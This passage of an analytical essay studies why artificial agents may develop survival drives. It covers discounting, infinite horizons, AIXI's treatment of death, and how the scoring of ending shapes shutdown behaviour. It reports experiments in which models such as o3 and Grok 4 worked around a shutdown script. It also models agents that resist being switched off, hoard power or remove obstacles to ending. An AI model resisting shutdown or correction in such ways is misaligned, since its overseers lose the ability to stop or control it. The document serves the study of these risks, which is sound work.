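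Another approach is to train the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubted that anyone could be confident that this training had worked. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods of interference that came up in training, and a patient agent would be willing to put a lot of effort into finding others. Its dislike might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually large gain from interfering.

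Another of Thornley's theorems shows that agents act on whether they prefer the button pressed or unpressed. Thorstad's reply gives a reason for more optimism. People usually switch off a machine for a reason, so a request to shut down is evidence about what will happen if the agent continues. Suppose the agent expected 1 unit per step, but after the request it believes there is a 1% chance that continuing will do harm worth 200 units per step. The expected value of continuing falls to about −1 per step, and more patience makes shutdown more attractive. This works only if the agent's evaluator counts the harms that worry its operators. Thorstad thinks those who expect catastrophe must show that the evaluator wouldn't count them.

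### Plans that a hyperbolic evaluator abandons

All the discounting so far has been exponential, with each extra step multiplying a reward's weight by the same factor γ. A hyperbolic evaluator instead gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1+kt). At k = 0.1, the weight halves after 10 steps, again after another 20, and again after another 40.

One explanation for this pattern is hazard. According to Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, a known and constant hazard justifies exponential discounting, but people in experiments behave as though the hazard fell with delay. According to *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, an agent that doesn't know its hazard should average the exponential weights over all the rates it considers possible. If those rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average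 weight at delay t is exactly 1/(1+kt).

Hyperbolic weights add up to infinity for every k, so in a safe world a hyperbolic evaluator with an infinite horizon would refuse any finite lump in order to continue. But the sum grows so slowly that at k = 0.1, the stream of 1 unit per step needs about 209,000 steps to be worth 100, and at k = 1 it needs more than 10⁴³. The infinite limit is therefore a poor guide to what such an evaluator favours over any realistic horizon.

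Hyperbolic evaluators also change their minds. Suppose an agent knows that in 1,000 steps it will be able to either take a lump sum of 100 units and end, or continue for exactly 200 more steps at 1 unit each. With k = 0.1, the lump sum is worth 0.99 units today and the 200 steps are worth 1.81, so the agent plans to continue. Roughly 70 steps before the offer, its preference switches to the lump sum. When the offer arrives, the lump sum is worth 100 units and the 200 steps only about 31, so the agent takes the lump sum and ends.

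An exponential evaluator never reverses its preference this way, because moving both options 1,000 steps closer multiplies their values by the same number. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* describes how psychologists have used such reversals to explain why people give up long-term plans for immediate rewards. An agent that foresees its own reversal has a reason to act early, perhaps by making sure it never receives the offer.

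A hyperbolic curve that comes from an unknown hazard needn't produce reversals if the agent learns. An agent that has survived 1,000 steps has strong evidence that its world is safe, so its k should fall from 0.1 to about 0.001. The remaining 200 steps are then worth about 183 units, and the agent refuses the lump as planned. Two agents with the same discount curve today can therefore behave differently later, depending on whether the curve represents a fixed taste or an estimate of danger.

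### Should a goal contain a discount rate at all?

That difference is at the centre of a dispute about how to write goals for artificial agents. Some people think an ideal goal should contain no discount rate, because an agent can work out for itself how much weight the future deserves, given that it might break down before a reward arrives and that distant events are hard to predict or influence. These factors vary with the agent's abilities and circumstances, so a rate that a designer fixes in advance will often be wrong. A chess program whose only goal is to win doesn't spend its first move calculating endgames, even though its goal contains no discount rate.

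Others think it is legitimate to care less about the distant future just because it is distant, and they point out that undiscounted totals can be infinite. The usual reply is that one can lengthen a finite horizon instead, and that a discount rate low enough to matter only after a billion years makes no practical difference.

Frank Ramsey's view that discounting later generations is morally indefensible implies that a life saved a century from now counts as much today as a life saved next year. Defenders of discounting accept only a weaker principle, that the date itself makes no difference. A life saved one year ahead must then count for as much when judged in 2126 as when judged in 2026. A hyperbolic evaluator satisfies this principle, since it applies the same curve afresh each year. If the evaluator must also keep to its earlier rankings, its discounting has to be exponential, but it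 can still use any rate.

The two positions have very different consequences for the survival drive when the agent can make its world safer. The table gives the value of each successive halving of the hazard in the 100-or-1 model.

| Permanent cut in the hazard | Gain with no discount rate in the goal | Gain with γ = 0.99 in the goal |
|---|---|---|
| From 2% to 1% | 50 | 16.7 |
| From 1% to 0.5% | 100 | 16.6 |
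| From 0.5% to 0.25% | 200 | 13.3 |

Without a discount rate in the goal, each halving of the risk is worth twice as much as the one before, so the agent will give up more for further safety as it becomes safer. With γ fixed at 0.99, the gains shrink, and the whole future is never worth more than 100 units however safe the world becomes. A built-in discount rate therefore limits the survival drive in a way that outside danger doesn't. But it also makes the agent neglect large benefits in the far future, and the agent may cause harm there for small gains now.

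### Constant risk and the future of humanity

In his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom applies an undiscounted evaluator to humanity as a whole. He argues that the future could contain so many lives that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than reaching that future sooner. This resembles the 100-or-1 choice with a civilisation in place of the agent, because faster progress brings only a limited gain compared with the value that survival makes possible.

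Thorstad has replied that a constant risk of extinction bounds the value of the future. If each century is worth 1 unit, with no discounting, and the risk of extinction is 10% per century, the hazard formula gives the whole future, including the present century, an expected value of 10 units.

Suppose people could remove all of this century's risk, after which it would return to 10% per century. They would avert a 10% chance of losing a future worth 10 centuries, which is a gain of 1 century. If the risk were 1% per century, they would avert a 1% chance of losing 100 centuries, which is also a gain of 1 century. So whatever the level of constant risk, making one century perfectly safe is worth one century of value, which is large but not astronomical.

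The conclusion depends heavily on the risk staying constant. If the risk is 10% this century and then falls permanently to 0.01% per century, the future after this century is worth 10,000 centuries, and removing this century's risk gains 1,000. Even a small chance of lasting safety has a large effect. If there is a 1% chance that the risk falls this far and a 99% chance that it stays at 10%, the gain is about 11 centuries, about 10 of which come from the 1% case.

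Bostrom's conclusion holds only if a civilisation can become lastingly safe, or if its value grows faster than the risk erodes it. Evaluating the future without discounting doesn't ensure either condition. An artificial agent is in a similar position, though protecting software for a million steps may be easier than protecting a civilisation for a million years.

### What tests on trained agents have varied

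A direct experiment would train the same kind of agent with several discount factors, or give it tasks of several lengths, and measure how often it avoids shutdown. In the 100-or-1 model with a hazard of 0.5%, for example, the agent's choice should switch near γ = 0.995. The experimenter would also have to check how far ahead the trained agent plans, since this may differ from the horizon of its reward.

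The recent tests that Thorstad discusses varied other factors. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen leading models to work through a list of maths problems, and told them partway that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 managed to answer later problems anyway in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

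Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. A long-horizon evaluator that valued its own continuation should have treated replacement as a reason to resist. The results better fit models that were trying to finish a short list of problems and had unclear instructions. Researchers could test this by changing how many problems remain when the shutdown notice arrives.

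Carissa Cullen and colleagues came closer to varying the horizon, because they let agents choose how long their game would last. The agents collected coins in a small grid and could delay the end of the game by moving onto a button. The researchers trained them using Thornley's proposed solution to the shutdown problem, which is to give agents no preference between futures of different lengths. Such an agent violates completeness, so the theorem on patience doesn't apply to it.

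The agents learned to choose almost at random between a short and a long game, and they collected nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. They could therefore plan well within a game without favouring the longer one. Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 99, an agent that only maximises coins collects 99, while one that picks the length at random averages 50. The loss grows without limit as the longer game becomes more rewarding, so it is largest when a patient evaluator would most favour continuing.

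## Whether the infinite limit is well defined

Suppose an agent can collect a prize once, at any step, and the prize at step t is worth t/(t+1) units. It is worth half a unit at step 1, 0.9 at step 9 and 0.999 at step 999. An undiscounted agent with a horizon of T steps waits until step T, because the prize keeps growing. As T grows, the best plan collects later and later, and in the limit the agent waits for ever and collects nothing.

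With an infinite horizon, no policy is best, because an agent that collects at any given step would have earned more by waiting one more step. Collecting at step 999 still comes within 0.001 units of the upper bound on what a policy can earn. But as the horizon grows, the best finite plans collect later and later, and their limit is never collecting, the only policy that earns zero.

Discounting removes the problem. Waiting from step t to step t+1 is worthwhile if

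γ × (t+1)/(t+2) > t/(t+1), which simplifies to (t+1)² < 1/(1−γ).

The agent therefore collects at about step 1/√(1−γ).

| Discount factor γ | Step at which the agent collects | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.999 | 31 | 0.97 |
| 0.99999 | 316 | 0.997 |
| 1 | Never | 0 |

A hazard works just as well. An undiscounted agent with a 0.1% chance of being ended at each step also collects at step 31.

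At every finite horizon T, the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown before step T, because it must survive to collect late. An agent that follows the limit plan also avoids shutdown, but its survival achieves nothing, and it would have done better to take half a unit at step 1 and end. Blackwell's guarantee of a policy that stays best as γ approaches 1 doesn't apply, because it covers only finite processes and this one needs a new state for every prize size.

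### Hutter's lazy immortals

Marcus Hutter, who devised the AIXI model of an ideal agent, used nearly the same example in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) and summarized the problem as "Immortal agents are lazy".

His *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) gives a second example, in which an agent that works s days in a row earns up to s² days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and then rest for 100. With 10,100 days, it is to work for 100 and then rest for 10,000. Shorter cycles do worse. For example, working two days for every four off gives holidays only two thirds of the time. As the lifetime grows, the agent puts off its holiday for longer, and in the limit it works every day and gets no reward.

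In this example, an agent that lives forever could do much better by working one day and resting one, then working two and resting four, then working three and resting nine, and so on. After 100 rounds it has spent 98.5% of its days resting, and the share tends to 100%. An evaluator that looks for the policy with the highest long-run average would approve of this plan. But someone who works out the best plan for each finite lifetime and then takes the limit of those plans gets the worst plan.

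An agent with a very short horizon can also postpone forever if the horizon moves forward at each step. Suppose the agent with the improving prize always looks two steps ahead. It plans to wait one step and then collect. One step later it makes the same comparison and waits again, so it never collects. Hutter notes that chess programs often use this kind of moving horizon to keep the search small.

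The same thing happens in the 100-or-1 choice if the offer stays open. An agent with a moving horizon always plans to shut down at the last step it can see, but that step moves further away as time passes, so the agent never shuts down. Unlike the agent with the improving prize, it still earns 1 unit per step.

Hutter thought that any sufficiently large fixed lifetime might work, such as 2 to the power 2¹⁶ steps, but he allowed that the choice of horizon could turn out to be a central problem for planning. He also conjectured that AIXI would behave correctly in the infinite limit if its environment didn't link distant times as strongly as the holiday example does.

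### Lessons without end

In an example from an online debate about discounting, a man plans to play go forever. Each win is worth 1 unit and each loss is worth −1. If he plays slowly, a game takes an hour and he wins 70% of the time. If he plays fast, a game takes 20 minutes and he wins 60% of the time. Both give him an infinite total, but he can still compare their average hourly gains. Fast play is better, at 0.6 units an hour against 0.4 for slow play.

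A local professional then offers him lessons. A week of lessons costs 50 units and keeps him away from the coffee shop, but permanently turns 1% of his remaining losses into wins. The cost is finite and the benefit goes on for ever, so he should take the lessons. The same reasoning applies every week after that, so he never plays again.

Suppose he plays fast for 40 hours a week, which earns him 24 units. The first week of lessons then leaves him 74 units worse off, counting the games he misses, but earns him an extra 0.96 units a week afterwards, so he recovers the loss in about 77 weeks. If he plans for ten years, he should take 106 weeks of lessons, which is a fifth of the time. If he plans for a century, he should take 332 weeks, or about 6% of the time. A longer horizon therefore means more lessons but a smaller share of his time. In the infinite limit, the share jumps to 100%, and he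 loses 50 units a week forever.

The survival argument relies on a sufficiently long stream of future value outweighing any one-off loss. This reasoning works well for one decision, but an agent that can make the same trade repeatedly may keep accepting losses for a better future that it never gets to enjoy.

### Power that nobody spends

Several commenters objected to Cannell's claim that patient planners with different goals all end up maximising their power. They argued that an AI that wants to empower someone would help them accumulate resources and then discourage them from spending any, because spending reduces power. One suggested that the AI might even try to turn them into someone who wants power for its own sake. Another doubted that limiting the time horizon would help, because a short horizon makes the AI short-sighted and a long one makes it hoard.

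Cannell agreed that a long view favours saving over spending. But he thought most spending converts one kind of power into another, as when someone strengthens their social position by paying for an evening with friends. If hoarding became a problem, designers could give the AI a discount rate closer to the person's own, or have it learn directly what people want in the short term.

The reply about conversion explains why a power-seeker would be active, but not why it would ever turn its power into what it values. The other remedies move away from the infinite limit, on which Cannell's claim depends. He acknowledged that too much discounting makes the plans diverge. He also expected people who no longer die of old age to discount less, which would make the hoarding problem worse.

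Survival itself can become something that an agent keeps investing in and never uses. Suppose an agent faces a hazard of 2% per step, and at each step it can either collect 1 unit or halve its hazard permanently. Without discounting, collecting from now on at a hazard of h is worth 1/h units, which is 50. Spending one step on protection first is worth

(1−h) × 2/h = 98 units.

So it halves the hazard, and since the same comparison applies at every step, it keeps doing so indefinitely. It has a 96% chance of surviving forever, but it never collects any units.

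An agent with an endless future and a γ of 1 spends its whole life on protection. An agent with a fixed horizon behaves far more sensibly. With 1,000 steps, it spends the first 13 on protection and tries to collect reward for the other 987. With a million steps, it spends the first 33 on protection. An agent with an endless future and a γ of 0.99 spends the first seven. All of these agents protect themselves first, even those with a fixed horizon, so the survival drive doesn't depend on the limit.

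### Bliss and cake

Economists who rejected discounting met the same problem early. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much a nation should save if it lasts forever and values every year equally. Its total enjoyment is infinite under many plans. Ramsey therefore took the highest rate of enjoyment the economy can reach or approach, which he called Bliss, and looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from it. *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions*, on the History of Economic Thought (HET) Website, describes this as a reverse welfare function.

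The shortfall can be finite, in which case a best plan can exist. Ramsey's rule is that

rate of saving × marginal utility of money = Bliss − present rate of enjoyment.

In his illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300 of it. That is a lot, but unlike the go player, the family still enjoys the rest each year.

Ramsey also found that someone who lives for a fixed number of years saves less than someone who lives for ever. If the fixed lifespan is long, they save at first and later run their savings down, which Ramsey called "splashing". Someone who lives for ever never reaches this second stage, so even where the infinite problem has a solution, that solution leaves out the splashing.

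Ramsey's method doesn't help the go player, because his total shortfall is infinite whether or not he ever stops taking lessons. If he stops, he falls short of perfect play by a fixed amount every week forever, and if he never stops, he keeps paying for them.

Another standard example also has no best plan. Someone has a cake of size 1 that doesn't spoil and gets √c units of utility from eating an amount c in one step. Eating the cake in equal pieces over T steps gives √T units in total, so 100 steps give 10 units and 10,000 steps give 100. Spreading the cake over more steps is always better, but in the limit the person eats nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best plan is to eat about 2% of the remaining cake at each step. Mitra and Sorger (2015), in *Noncooperative Resource Exploitation by Patient Players*, trace the finding that no best plan exists without discounting to work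 by David Gale in the 1960s. Leung (2009), in *Cake eating, exhaustible resource extraction, life-cycle saving, and non-atomic games*, examined problems from several related fields that have no solution.

Mitra and Sorger found that competition can restore a solution. If three people with this utility function share the cake, none can safely leave it for later, because the others will eat it. Even without discounting, there is an equilibrium in which each person eats a quarter of the remaining cake at every step. Rivals thus have much the same effect as a hazard, since whatever the agent saves may be lost.

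In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans set out conditions that a numerical score for endless streams of rewards might reasonably meet, such as giving similar scores to similar streams and ranking them the same way when everything shifts by a year. He showed that any score that meets these conditions must favour earlier rewards in at least some cases. A completely patient evaluator therefore usually has to leave some streams unranked or ignore some differences between them.

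### What different scoring rules leave out

Plain totals can't distinguish two endless futures with infinite totals, even when the futures differ only at the start. Bostrom (2011) points out in *Infinite Ethics* that adding or subtracting a finite amount doesn't change an infinite total. An agent that earns 1 unit per step forever and compares futures only by their totals therefore has no reason to avoid losing a billion units first.

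The overtaking rule does better because it compares running totals. Bostrom describes an immortal whose days are worth 3, 2, 3, 2 and so on, and another life whose days are worth 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on. Each life is better on infinitely many days, so comparing them day by day doesn't show which is better overall. But the first life's running total is higher from the fourth day onwards. The rule relies on the days of a single agent's life coming in order. An evaluator that cares about endlessly many people or copies may have no natural order to use.

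Even with an order, overtaking can fail. In one of Hutter's examples, the agent receives 1 unit per step for one step, nothing for two steps, 1 unit per step for four, nothing for eight, and so on, with each era twice as long as the last. The running average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, so the long-run average doesn't exist. If the agent could instead enter an end state worth 0.5 units per step, the totals for the two options would keep passing each other forever, so overtaking wouldn't rank them.

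Discounting gives a value for every discount factor γ below 1, but that value doesn't converge as γ approaches 1. On a scale where a constant 1 per step scores 1, the value of the eras keeps oscillating between about 0.497 and 0.503. The agent therefore prefers continuing at some discount factors and ending at others, no matter how close γ is to 1.

Hutter's main theorem on the subject is that the average reward over a whole life and the discounted value of what remains, seen from later and later dates, have the same limit if both limits exist. This holds for any bounded rewards and any discount weights that never rise and have a finite sum. But the discount weights stay fixed while the date moves, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent's choices settle as γ approaches 1. Even a simple reward stream can lack one of the limits. For rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, the average tends to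 0.5, but the remaining value at γ = 0.9 alternates forever between 0.53 and 0.47.

The long-run average has a more serious defect for the survival argument. Suppose an agent lives for N steps, earns S units in total, and then enters an end state worth e units per step. Its average over T steps is

(S + (T − N)e)/T, which tends to e as T grows.

If the end state is worth the same whenever it begins, all policies that are certain to end the agent eventually have the same long-run average, however long the agent lives first. This is true whether or not the end state is worth zero, and it remains true when the ending date is random, provided that the rewards are bounded. The shield described earlier raises the agent's expected total from 50 units to 250, but the long-run average is zero with or without it, so an agent that maximises only the average has no reason to build it.

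The result is also very sensitive to small hazards. With no hazard, an agent that earns 1 unit per step has an average of 1 and would refuse any one-off gain that required it to stop. With a constant hazard of one in a trillion per step, its average is zero and it has no reason to continue. For an undiscounted agent with a horizon of a million steps, the same hazard lowers the expected total by only about half a unit out of a million.

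| Comparison | γ approaching 1 | Long-run average | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting the improving prize at step 999 or at step 9 | Step 999 | Tie | Step 999 |
| Building the shield or not, by expected totals | Shield | Tie | Shield |
| Eras of doubling length or 0.5 per step | Never settles | Undefined | Unranked |

### A horizon that grows with age

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* also considers discount weights that depend on the date instead of the delay. In one example, a reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)). The weights from step k onwards add up to 1/k, and half of that total lies within the next k steps, so the agent's effective horizon equals its age. Hutter thought this had some appeal, since people of a given age seldom plan for more years than they have already lived. Because each date keeps the same weight, the agent doesn't abandon its plans the way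 a hyperbolic evaluator does.

In the 100-or-1 choice, such an agent's survival drive strengthens with age. At age k, continuing is worth 1/k and the lump is worth 100/(k(k+1)). The agent takes the 100 units before age 99, is indifferent at 99, and refuses from age 100. If the lump is a million units, it refuses from age one million. The agent eventually refuses a lump of any fixed size, even though its evaluator assigns the future a finite value at every age.

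This agent also collects the improving prize at step 1, because the weights fall faster than the prize grows. It avoids endless waiting but gives up almost half of what it could have had.

### Where a long finite horizon is enough

Most of the survival argument does not require an infinite future. In the 100-or-1 choice, 101 steps are enough to make the agent continue. In the hub example, going from γ = 0.99 to the limit adds only 0.4 percentage points to the share of random goals that favour avoiding shutdown. Protection against a hazard also becomes worthwhile at quite short horizons.

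Stronger claims require the infinite limit. An agent with a fixed finite horizon and bounded rewards will always agree to end in exchange for a large enough lump sum of reward, so only an unlimited horizon supports the claim that no finite offer would persuade an agent to end. Hollerith's view that only permanent effects matter also depends on the limit. So does Cannell's hope that different goals call for the same plan throughout, because planners with finite horizons eventually have to use what they have saved, and they will use it for different things.

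Planners with different long horizons can still act alike for a long time. The go player takes lessons for the first 106 weeks whether he plans for ten years or a hundred. Agents with the improving prize wait for the first 999 steps whether their horizon is 1,000 steps or a million. In both examples, the infinite limit correctly predicts how a far-sighted agent starts out, including its reason to stay in existence, but not that the agent eventually stops preparing. The example with eras of doubling length is an exception, because even the agent's first choice depends on exactly where its horizon falls.

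## How ending is scored, and goals that can be finished

Suppose an agent receives 0.4 units of reward per step while it runs, and its evaluator scores the end state at zero. Continuing for 1,000 steps is worth 400 units and ending at once is worth nothing, so the agent continues. If every reward it receives while running is reduced by 1, continuing is worth −600 units and the agent ends at once, even though the world and the ranking of activities by reward are unchanged.

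| Change to the scoring | Per step while running | Per step after ending | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0 | Continue |
| Double every reward | 0.8 | 0 | Continue |
| Subtract 1 while running | −0.6 | 0 | End |
| Subtract 1 while running and after ending | −0.6 | −1 | Continue |

Subtracting c from each reward lowers a future's total by c for every step the agent runs. If every future has the same length, this doesn't change how they rank. In a game that always lasts 50 moves, for example, shifting the score for each move from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 makes no difference. But if the agent's choices affect how long it runs, the subtraction penalizes longer futures more than shorter ones. This is still true with discounting, because an endless future loses c/(1−γ), while a future of N steps loses the smaller amount c(1−γᴺ)/(1−γ).

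A longer horizon magnifies whichever preference the scoring creates. The agent that scores −0.6 per step avoids losing 6 units over a 10-step horizon by ending at once, and 600 units over a 1,000-step horizon. The score for ending therefore matters a great deal to a patient agent, yet often nobody chose it deliberately.

### Survival bonuses that nobody intended

Programmers have run into this by accident in adversarial imitation learning, which trains agents to copy an expert. A program called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for behaviour that looks like the expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that such algorithms implicitly give zero reward to everything after an episode ends.

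Let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert. One common reward is −log(1−D), which is never negative, so the agent gets reward for every step on which it doesn't finish. Another is log D, which is never positive, so each step lowers the agent's total reward and encourages it to stop early.

Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another agent takes a detour, returning from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The discriminator gives it almost no reward for turning back, but the agent collects the reward for moving from state 1 to state 2 twice. With γ at 0.99, and rewards of 0.3 for that move and 0.477 for the last one, the expert's route scores about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06. If the rewards stayed fixed, an agent that moved between the two states forever would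 score about 15. The direct route scores higher only when γ is below about 0.73, so in this case a longer horizon makes the agent avoid the goal the expert was demonstrating.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two tendencies survival bias and termination bias, and traces both to the implicit zero. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, includes two tasks that expose them. In both, the agent can move between two states until time runs out, or enter an end state early. The reward for each step is +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well on the second task and badly on the first, so a good score on one task alone may reflect bias rather than learning.

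Kostrikov and colleagues address this by learning a reward for the end state from the expert's demonstrations, as they do for any other state. This works less well when a task can end in several ways and only some count as success. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) also questions whether zero is neutral, since it is too low if rewards are always positive and too high if they are always negative. It proposes setting the value after ending deliberately low, whatever the rewards. This amounts to a built-in survival drive, which suits tasks where ending usually means failure but is wrong for an agent that should accept being switched off.

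### What AIXI makes of death

At each step AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. Each of its hypotheses about what will come next is a program. It gives shorter programs more weight and adjusts the weights as evidence arrives. Some of these programs stop producing output, and no general procedure can identify them all in advance. AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can therefore add up to less than 1.

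Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpreted the missing probability as the chance of death. If the agent gives one percept a probability of 0.6, another 0.3 and all others zero, the remaining 0.1 is its chance of dying at that step. An agent that gets no percept can take no further action, because its policy chooses actions only in response to percepts. They proved that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, this kind of death is equivalent to permanently entering a state with zero reward. AIXI therefore behaves as if death scored zero, although its definition does not specify a score for death.

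Two of their theorems concern an agent that already knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death, provided it has some better option. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. The fatal action brings no percept and so no reward, which makes death the worst possible outcome on a scale from 0 to 1 and the best on a scale from −1 to 0. These results hold for both patient and impatient agents, because the agent has no one-off gain to weigh against the future.

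In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give an example of a trade-off between reward and survival. A safe action gives a reward of 1 per step. A perilous action gives 2, but half the time it ends the agent before the reward arrives. The rewards are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which corresponds to γ = 0.5. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, and always choosing the perilous one is worth 2/3.

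Subtracting 0.9 from both rewards makes playing safe worth 0.1 and taking the risk worth about 0.37, so the agent now takes the risk, even though both rewards are still positive. Above γ = 0.9, the agent is patient enough that the safe action is better again. But if more than 1 is subtracted, the safe reward is negative and the agent takes the risk however patient it is. A very patient agent's choice therefore depends on whether the reward for staying alive is above zero, and hardly at all on how far above.

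AIXI doesn't know its true environment, and it can learn about mortal danger only by surviving it. Martin and colleagues compared a dangerous environment with a safe one that produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills the agent. Each time the agent survives a risk, its belief shifts towards the safe environment, and it never shifts back because the agent can't observe its own death. If the dangerous environment has a 1% chance of killing the agent at each step, and the agent starts out considering both environments equally likely, its odds on the dangerous one fall to about 0.37 to 1 after surviving 100 steps and about 1 to 23,000 after 1,000. Martin and colleagues proved that, on the path it actually follows, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero whatever the true hazard.

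The estimate covers only risks that the agent takes. If it lives beside a cliff and never jumps, its survival is no evidence about jumping, so it can go on believing that a jump would kill it. AIXI may thus become certain that it will live forever without believing that it is immortal. This gives a long-lived AIXI an odd survival drive. It still avoids cliffs, but it sees less and less reason to use protection, such as the shield that took away half a unit of reward per step, against a hazard that it has survived so far.

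Martin and colleagues tentatively suggested that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire. An agent that wanted to end would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, and nobody would have to specify in advance how much ability was too dangerous. They acknowledged that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and would need a relatively safe way to end. The agent would also be useless if it could reach a simple off switch, because it would end itself before doing any work. Without that access, it has reason to remove whatever prevents it from ending itself, and a longer horizon strengthens that reason.

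Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the missing probability measures death, and say they know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. A program that stops producing output may just have no further prediction. On this view the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next, and a cautious agent would assume the worst possible continuation. With rewards between 0 and 1, that continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, so the agent acts as if it faced death. With rewards between −1 and 0, it gives −1 forever, so the agent avoids the histories that Martin and colleagues' agent seeks. The result that agents with negative rewards seek death therefore depends on interpreting the missing probability as death.

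### Goals achieved once and goals kept true

If rewards, positive or negative, never stop, a longer horizon always includes more of them. Many ordinary goals don't work this way. Suppose an agent scores 1 if it ever delivers a parcel and 0 otherwise. Its future is worth at most 1, however long the horizon. Until the delivery, it has a reason to survive, and without discounting it will choose a month-long route that is 99.9% reliable over an hour-long route that is 99% reliable. Once the parcel has arrived, the agent scores the same whether it continues or ends.

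But the agent may not be certain that it has finished. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the parcel went to the wrong house. At each further step the agent can check and correct any mistake, which halves the remaining chance of failure. The first check adds half a percentage point to its chance of success, the next a quarter, and so on without end. If staying on carries no penalty, the agent never stops checking, and it has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off.

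This argument holds only if the evaluator counts the delivery itself rather than the agent's record of it, the agent can still correct a failed delivery, and staying on loses less score than the next check adds. If each step deducts one ten-thousandth of a delivery, the agent checks six times and then ends. Even with no deduction, a longer horizon adds little, because all the future checks together are worth at most one hundredth of a delivery. The agent would end in exchange for anything worth more than that. The danger is that an evaluator that counts only the parcel deducts nothing for resisting, so even a tiny gain is enough reason to resist.

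The horizon matters more when the agent must keep a goal true than when it can finish the goal. Suppose the agent scores 1 for every step on which a parcel is still safe. The chance that a thief takes the parcel is 1% per step if nobody guards it and 0.1% if the agent does. Guarding adds about 0.4 to the expected score over 10 steps, about 32 over 100 steps, and 900 with no limit. Delivering the parcel is also a modest goal, but the score available from it doesn't keep growing with the horizon.

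### Goals with a closing date, a ceiling or a range

Tyler's clause for the year 2100 also limits what a longer horizon can add. If the evaluator counts nothing after a closing date, extending the horizon past that date has no effect. As the date approaches, fewer steps remain for the evaluator to count, so the agent's survival drive weakens.

Counting nothing after 2100 makes the agent indifferent to whether it keeps running after that date, but doesn't give it a reason to switch itself off. To do that, the evaluator would have to penalize every step the agent runs after 2100. With an endless horizon, those penalties could outweigh everything the agent had gained beforehand, giving it a reason to make sure nobody could ever restart it. An agent slightly unsure of the date also has a reason to keep working, like the agent that is unsure about its parcel.

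A ceiling on the total has a similar effect. If the evaluator stops counting at 100 units, the lump reaches the ceiling immediately and the steady stream reaches it after 100 steps. The agent is indifferent if there is no hazard, and takes the lump if there is even a slight one. A ceiling of 1,000 units restores the drive to continue, but only until the agent has earned 1,000. Limiting the reward on each step doesn't help, because even at 1 unit per step the total grows without limit.

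Turner found that satisficers tend towards the larger set of outcomes just as maximisers do, although designers sometimes hope that an agent that settles for "good enough" will be less driven. He defines a satisficer as an agent that chooses at random among all the plans whose expected utility passes a threshold. In the hub example, each of the ten permanent states is equally likely to pass the threshold and equally likely to be chosen. A patient satisficer with at least one acceptable plan therefore avoids shutdown nine times in ten, as often as a maximiser does.

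The result depends on what the agent chooses at random. In Turner's Pac-Man example, a player who picks a random final position and then navigates to it must usually survive the first level, because most positions lie beyond it, but a player who makes random moves runs into a ghost almost at once. A satisficer that considers ending first and accepts the first plan that meets its threshold would also end. Lowering an agent's ambitions therefore weakens its survival drive only if the way it searches for plans doesn't favour staying on.

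Homeostatic goals ask the agent to keep certain quantities within a range. In an online discussion of whether capable agents must pursue a single goal without limit, one participant defended such goals by describing an agent that looks for water when its supply runs low, earns money when it needs to buy water, and otherwise rests. He argued that people can predict when such an agent will turn against them, because each drive switches off once the agent has enough of what it needs. A critic asked whether the agent would also act to reduce the chance of losing its balance in future, arguing that if it did, it was really a maximiser, and if it didn't, it would never be very powerful. The first participant replied that the agent would act only when it predicted that a quantity would leave its range, and would stop as soon as the prediction was acceptable again.

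The strength of this reply depends on how far ahead the homeostatic agent predicts. Suppose it acts when the chance of leaving the range exceeds 5%, and a supply failure has a probability of 0.1% per step. If it looks 10 steps ahead, it predicts a 1% chance of a failure and rests. If it looks 100 steps ahead, it predicts a 9.5% chance and acts. With no limit on how far it looks, any constant chance of failure per step makes an eventual failure certain, so it never rests.

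The agent's behavior also depends on how being switched off is scored. The agent protects itself if being switched off counts as leaving the range, but if it counts as having no needs, switching off is the surest way to meet all its needs.

### Goals that minimise something bad

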